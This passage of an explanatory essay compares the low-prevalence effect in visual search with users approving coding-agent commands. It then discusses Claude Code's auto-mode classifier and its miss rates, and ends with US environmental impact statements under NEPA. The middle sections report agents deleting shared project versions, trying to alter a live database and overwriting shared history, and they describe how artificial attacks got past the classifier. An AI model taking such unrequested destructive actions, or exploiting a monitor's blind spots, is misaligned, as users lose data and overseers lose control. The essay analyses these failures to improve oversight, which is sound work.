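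Later experiments found the same pattern with other materials. In one, described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, people looking for guns and knives in pictures of baggage missed about 20 percent when there were 20 weapons in 40 bags, and about 40 percent when the same 20 weapons were spread over 1,000 bags. In a game described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The common and rare items were different, so some of the rare ones may also have been harder to see.

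Experts make the same mistakes at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the practice. The second reading was in a laboratory, so rarity was not the only difference, but Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been at least as motivated when they believed the patients were real.

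Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study what changes when targets become rare. People still distinguished targets from other things about as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

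Imagine a user who gives each command a suspicion score. Harmless commands average 0 and harmful ones average 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If 100 of 10,000 commands are harmful, the user's results depend on the score at which they refuse:

| Refuse above a score of | Harmful commands approved | Harmless commands refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
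| 1.8 | 42 | 356 | 398 |

The higher threshold reduces the total number of errors by three quarters, so it is a sensible way to account for how rare harmful commands are if all errors are equally serious. But it also lets through more than twice as many harmful commands, which makes it a poor choice if one of them can delete a company's database.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This would make the effect more like habituation, and both explanations may be partly right.

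These experiments all used pictures, whereas a permission prompt is a line of text that the user has to understand. The rare-target effect could be weaker for text, because there is less to search, or stronger, because a user can approve a command without reading it. Feedback may also strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. A user who approves a command and sees the work continue normally gets similar feedback, that approving was fine.

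### Planting dangerous requests

If harmful requests are too rare, a developer could add fake ones, as airports do with images of weapons. Many countries require the airport system, called Threat Image Projection. Screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a planted image, and those who miss too many must have more training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Participants looked for a letter T among L-like shapes. A real T appeared in 25 of 250 displays. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that each contained a T, and showed participants where it was after they answered. People then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

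A second experiment had two possible targets, T and O. When all the planted targets were Ts, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. In a third experiment, which used eye tracking, the share of real targets that people found rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, but they did not examine more of each display. They looked first at shapes that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often, which helps explain the result of the second experiment.

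Developers can plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of, as with sabotage planted among an AI's small tasks. This is a serious limitation for coding agents. Planting commands that delete files would probably make users better at noticing deletions, but might not help them notice a command that sends a password to an outside server.

Another difficulty is the number of fakes needed. Becker and colleagues added one planted display for every five real ones, which raised the share with a target from 10 to 25 percent. If one in 1,000 real commands were harmful, a developer would have to add about 330 fakes per 1,000 real commands to reach 25 percent. Adding nine would raise the share to 1 percent, but the radiologists missed 30 percent of cancers at roughly that level. Users who turn off prompts because there are too many are unlikely to welcome hundreds more.

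Other tests of planting have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted items improved detection no more than having two people check each case.

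Planting fakes is better for measuring reviewers than for improving them. A few fakes a month per user would be enough to estimate how often users as a group refuse dangerous commands, and would add little to their work. Evans and colleagues suggested using planted cases to audit radiologists, and Anthropic's experiment with the testers was effectively an audit of this kind. Developers could repeat it with volunteers working on their own projects, which would address the original experiment's main weakness.

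### How supervision changes with experience

Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. About half of command-line users of Claude Code have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks off. This fits Yudkowsky's remarks about burdensome approvals.

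Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users' oversight of the agent changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users.

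Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, but the reasons for interrupting suggest that users are mostly concerned with the quality of the work. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. The next, at 17 percent, was that the agent was slow or doing too much. Preventing harm is not among the five common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

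An interruption also comes after the agent has started. This is fine for a badly written function, which the user can rewrite, but not for an email that has already gone to a customer. People also do not concentrate their supervision on the hardest work. Among actions taken through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87 percent of those in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, against 67 percent in complex ones. These figures rely on classifications by Anthropic's language model, which had no access to any review outside the data. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

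### A classifier in place of the user

The classifier in the experiment with testers is part of Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic built it for users who would otherwise turn off all prompts. Anthropic's engineering post describes several cases from its own work in which an agent went further than its user intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of a project, and another tried to change a live database.

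For each action that reaches it, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the contents of any script the agent has written. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive explanation cannot lead it to approve an action. Withholding them from human reviewers would be a useful precaution too.

The decision has two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes or no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

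| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping allowed | Artificial leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of the 52 cases, and the true rate could easily be between 9 and 30 percent. The figure may also be too low, because the cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test leaves out harms that nobody noticed.

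In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. In terms of the four conditions, the classifier detected the harmful effect but did not veto it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed its benefits.

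Anthropic later compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The result supports the experiment with testers, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have missed some kinds of harm.

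Even so, the classifier seems likely to stop more dangerous commands than a typical user does. But Anthropic says the change is arguably a step backwards for careful users, and recommends that people still review important changes to live systems themselves.

### Reducing the number of decisions

Developers can also reduce the number of actions that need a decision, for example by running the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if nobody notices the command. This protection depends on setting the right limits. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because users must configure each new ability, and says that work needing the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using auto mode in isolated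 environments because the classifier can allow risky actions.

Another way is to let the agent take reversible actions freely. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because users can review them with version control. Only 0.8 percent of the nearly one million actions in Anthropic's autonomy study appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions and asked only about the irreversible ones would ask four times. However, someone has to notice a mistake before they can reverse it, and by then other work may depend on it. Many small edits can also add up to a serious change, as with wells approved one at a time.

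Whether an action is reversible can also depend on circumstances that the command doesn't show. Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work before a command such as `git reset --hard`, and checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before `git push`. These checks give the classifier some information about what each command would do. They amount to a very short consequence report that covers only the immediate effect, but the software can look up the facts instead of forecasting them.

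Some evidence suggests that such information helps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and sent Anthropic some of those that got past the classifier. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, including the state of the project and who could see it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic also made other changes, so the extra information may not account for all the improvement.

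The prompt could include the same facts, so that a user would read "this will erase changes to three files" beside the command. Developers could also limit prompts to actions with a large predicted effect, which would make harmful requests a larger share of those the user sees. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a user who sees every request sees one harmful request per 1,000. If the user saw only the requests that auto mode's classifier flags, and its published error rates held, they would see about 48 prompts, of which eight, or one in six, would be harmful. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people would miss far fewer harmful requests at this rate, and they would have more time for each prompt. In practice, auto mode prompts the user even less often. It instructs the agent to find a safer way and prompts the user only if the agent is stuck, for example after three blocked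 actions in a row or 20 in a session.

In this example, the user is never asked to approve the other two harmful actions. Under selective prompting, an error in the prediction means the user is neither warned nor asked. If the software wrongly records a public server as private, the agent will publish the code without asking, so even a user who would have recognised the server's address gets no chance to object.

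## Environmental impact statements

On January 1, 1970, President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Before approving a major project, US federal agencies must now describe in a "detailed statement" how it would affect the environment. This document became known as an environmental impact statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. The requirement covers the government's own projects and other people's projects that it permits or funds. Agencies have therefore been recording their predictions for more than fifty years, and researchers have compared some of them with what happened.

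### From notice to decision

More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). An agency has to write a full statement only if it can reasonably foresee a significant effect. Otherwise it writes a shorter environmental assessment or applies a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that normally have little effect. These two routes account for about 99 percent of reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, analysed 1,903 final statements from 2010 to 2024, or about 127 a year, in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

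A full review usually has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The agency announces that it will write a statement and asks the public which effects and alternatives it should study.
2. **Alternatives.** It chooses a reasonable range of feasible ways to meet the project's purpose, and adds the option of taking no action as a baseline.
3. **Predicted effects.** It predicts the "reasonably foreseeable" effects, in the words of the U.S. Code, and identifies the harmful ones that nobody could avoid if the project went ahead. It also lists any federal resources that the project would commit irreversibly.
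4. **Comment.** It publishes a draft. Other agencies and the public comment, and the final statement includes the agency's replies.
5. **Decision.** It publishes a record of decision, which sets out what it has chosen to do.

The Act also requires the agency to consult any other federal agency with special expertise in one of the effects (Department of Energy, 2025). An agency planning a road, for example, doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge of fish to predict how the road would affect them.

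This sequence comes partly from the Act and partly from government-wide rules, which the council withdrew in April 2025. Agencies now write their own procedures, so the details vary.

### Disclosure without a veto

The Act does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option, or even to avoid a disastrous one. The Supreme Court wrote in 1989 that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". If the town in the earlier examples needed a federal permit for its wells, an agency could predict that the farms would lose their water, publish the prediction and still grant the permit.

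Other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, may still forbid the project. Under NEPA, a court can cancel an approval because the agency failed to examine an important effect properly, but not because the effect is bad. An agency can therefore run more legal risk by leaving out a moderate harm than by approving a severe one that it has fully described.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020), a research centre at Utah State University, would prefer laws that protect the environment directly. A legal limit on how far groundwater may fall would protect the farms better than a prediction that the agency is free to ignore. But people can only write rules against harms they have thought of, and an impact statement can reveal harms that no rule mentions. The public can then object before the agency commits itself, which is one of the purposes listed in a draft letter by law professors,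 published by Legal Planet (2020).

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

To check a prediction, somebody has to return years later and measure what happened. Only a handful of studies have done this, according to *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* quotes Joanne Treweek, who has studied ecological assessments, as arguing that the lack of monitoring had held back better methods of prediction and made such assessments useless for regulation.

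In the United States, the book *Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) examined the content and predictive accuracy of impact statements. *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) found predictions to be less than 50 percent accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer. This figure could mean that fewer than half of the predictions came true, or that the typical prediction was wrong by more than half. In the second sense, if a mine was predicted to produce 10 tonnes of dust and produced 25, the prediction was 40 percent accurate.

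*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, a British audit published in 2000, examined 865 predictions for 28 projects that had received planning permission. The researchers visited the sites, interviewed people and studied documents.

| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to audit | 377 | 44% |

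The researchers could test 488 of the predictions, and 79 percent of those were accurate or nearly so. This is a respectable record, but it leaves out the other 377 predictions. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 44 percent, if all of those were wrong, to 88 percent, if all were right. It could be well below 79 percent if the predictions that are easiest to test are also the easiest to get right.

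A prediction may be untestable because nobody took the necessary measurements, or because it is too vague. For example, "Some disturbance to wildlife is possible" is compatible with almost any outcome, whereas "Noise at the nearest house will rise by three decibels" can turn out to be wrong. A vague warning may still prompt a reader to ask questions, but it doesn't help anyone compare two routes for a road, and forecasters can't learn from it.

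An audit of this kind also misses effects that the statement didn't predict, because it starts from the statement's predictions. If a new road floods a village and the statement never mentioned flooding, the audit has no prediction to mark as wrong, so the statement could score 100 percent despite omitting the project's worst effect. To find such omissions, researchers have to start from the project's actual effects and check whether the statement predicted them.

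*A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component* compared the animals recorded during ten years of monitoring at Olympic Dam, a mine in South Australia, with those in the mine's impact statement. The statement had confirmed or predicted more than 95 percent of the amphibian, reptile and bird species, but did less well on mammals. The study found that the statement's review of existing literature had been essential and its short field survey had been of little value. This comparison tests how well the statement identified the animals living there, which is easier than predicting how the mine would affect them.

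Percentages also weight every prediction equally, so an impact statement counts as 90 percent accurate if it is right about nine trivial effects and wrong about one that poisons a river.

### How long statements are

Even accurate predictions help only the officials who read them. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) covers 656 final statements, which averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. A quarter had at least 748 pages. The appendices averaged another 1,042 pages. At two minutes a page, reading an average statement with its appendices would take about 57 hours. Statements include summaries, but an official who reads only the summary relies on the judgment of whoever chose its contents.

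The council's old rules already said the main text should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually large or complex proposals. Agencies often exceeded these limits. Of the final statements from 2018, only 19 percent had a main text of 150 pages or fewer, and 51 percent had 300 or fewer.

In 2023, Congress added firmer page limits to the Act itself. A statement may not exceed 150 pages, or 300 if the proposed action is extraordinarily complex, not counting citations and appendices. An agency can therefore comply by moving its analysis into an appendix. The official then has a shorter document to read, but the agency may not have less work to do in writing it, and the choice of what goes in the main text matters more.

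Congress also set a deadline of two years, which agencies can extend. The median time from the first notice to the final statement had already fallen from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, when 41 percent of statements took two years or less. The Council on Environmental Quality says it is too early to judge the deadline because agencies began many of these statements before the reforms. Fifteen of the 1,903 reviews took between 13 and 14 years. These times include pauses when nobody was working on the statement. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends such reviews, argues that they are rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

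### Why agencies write so much

One explanation for the length of these statements is fear of lawsuits. A court may cancel an approval because the statement left out an effect, but not because it included an unnecessary chapter, so agencies have a reason to add material. The council lists possible legal challenges as one factor in length, and Dobkin (2025), in *NEPA Narrowed*, writes that litigation has made reviews broader, more complex and slower.

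The other explanation is that large projects have many effects that a decision maker needs to know about. In their 2020 draft letter, the law professors warned that arbitrary limits on time and length would undermine the reviews the Act requires.

The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, found that agencies that took longer to prepare their documents tended to win more often in court. Agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit as others. These findings fit both explanations, since a longer document may be better protected against lawsuits or may be of higher quality. They may also reflect the kind of work each agency does, because people may be more willing to sue over logging than over widening a road.

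Lawsuits are rare overall. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) cites a study that found one lawsuit for every 450 decisions under the Act between 2001 and 2013, and notes that agencies win most cases. But this average is a poor guide to the risk for a full statement, because nearly all decisions use the shorter routes. Suppose that 45,000 decisions include 450 full statements and lead to 100 lawsuits. If every lawsuit challenged a different full statement, 22 percent of the statements would be challenged in court. With odds like these, an agency preparing a full statement could reasonably worry about being sued.

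How much agencies write to satisfy courts also depends on what courts expect a statement to cover. In a 2025 case about a railway, the Supreme Court lowered those expectations.

### Where the chain of effects may stop

Seven counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates US railways, to approve about 88 miles of track connecting Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. Trains could then carry the basin's waxy crude oil to refineries in Texas, Louisiana and elsewhere. Cheaper access to those refineries would encourage more drilling in Utah ("upstream") and more refining on the Gulf Coast ("downstream"). These are follow-on effects, since they would result from the railway working as intended.

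The board's statement was 3,600 pages long, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In it, the board acknowledged that oil production would probably rise, and estimated the greenhouse gases from burning the refined fuel, the last consequence in the chain. But it did not analyse in detail the earlier effects of drilling and refining, such as damage to wildlife near the wells and pollution near the refineries.

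Eagle County, in neighbouring Colorado, and several environmental groups challenged the approval. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for them on this point and cancelled parts of both the statement and the approval. The court reasoned that the board could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its benefits, so the board had to know what the harm would be. Nobody disputed that the railway's purpose was to expand oil production.

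The Supreme Court reversed this decision in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, but for two different reasons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) describes.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a majority of five, held that courts should give agencies "substantial deference" over what to study and in how much detail, if their choices are reasonable. An agency may draw a "manageable line" around the effects of the project in front of it. It need not study other projects that are separate in time or place, even if it can foresee them and they would not happen without its approval.

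Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, relied on a narrower argument about the board's powers. Railways are common carriers and cannot turn away freight because of what it is. The board therefore could not lawfully reject the line because it would carry oil. The board did not have to study drilling or refining, since no finding about either could have changed its decision.

The two arguments could lead to different results in another case. Suppose an agency has the power to refuse a pipeline because of the damage that new wells at one end would do. The agency would have to study the wells under Sotomayor's test, but under Kavanaugh's it might be able to treat them as separate projects and leave them out.

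Sotomayor's test has the advantage of tying the work to a decision, but the deciding agency isn't a statement's only reader. People who live beside a refinery could use the forecast to prepare or to object elsewhere, and Congress could use it to decide whether the board should have wider powers. However, a railway regulator is poorly suited to write a study of refineries, and the counties would have to wait while it wrote one.

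Columbia Law School argues that the ruling is narrower than its language suggests. The majority accepted that effects may still count if they occur later or outside the project's boundaries. It also said an agency might have to consider a second project, such as housing built next to a ski resort at the same time. Agencies that manage public land have much broader duties than the railway board, so they may have to study what happens to the oil they allow companies to extract.

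The Congressional Research Service sees a possible break with earlier practice, in which courts required agencies to consider the combined effects of several projects and stopped them from dividing one project into pieces to avoid a fuller review. If every agency reviews only its own project, a harm that builds up across several may not appear in any statement. Other regulators could consider that harm, but only if the drilling or refining needs their approval and their rules require them to look at the combined effect.

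The ruling also weakens the main penalty for leaving something out of a statement. Hogan Lovells advises that a court should no longer cancel a project's approval if the agency could correct an inadequate statement with further analysis.

### Whether statements change decisions

It is hard to measure how much impact statements influence decisions, because nobody can observe the same project with and without a review. Officials may drop the worst option before they publish a draft, or a developer may redesign a project so that it needs only a short assessment. Comparing the draft with the final decision would miss both changes.

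Of the 1,903 final statements in the council's figures published by the end of 2024, 1,768 (93 percent) had a signed record of decision by November 30 of that year. Some of the others were too recent to have one. The 93 percent isn't an approval rate, because an agency may use its record of decision to approve a modified project or to take no action. The figures also exclude statements that agencies are known to have cancelled or withdrawn, where the review is most likely to have stopped a project.

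Public comments often seem to lead to little rewriting. The median statement grew by only 33 pages between draft and final version, and comments and replies typically made up most of the growth. Page counts are a crude measure, though, since an agency can move a road away from a wetland by changing one map.

The Utah railway's statement had a more modest influence, as the board approved the line but set conditions intended to reduce its environmental impact. If this is typical, statements affect how agencies build things more than whether they build them. An early assessment, *The National Environmental Policy Act*, argued that the value of statements in educating officials, reforming procedures and forcing action greatly outweighed any misuse. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, since an agency that has to employ ecologists to write statements may also consult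 them when it designs projects.

Conditions protect the environment only if developers keep to them. *Environmental auditing*, a 1992 study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, checked compliance separately from the accuracy of the predictions and the success of the review procedure, and found the results encouraging in some respects. Separate checks are useful because a prediction can fail through no fault of the forecaster. If a statement says that fish will survive as long as the builder installs screens, and the builder never installs them, the dead fish are evidence of poor enforcement rather than a flaw in the river model.
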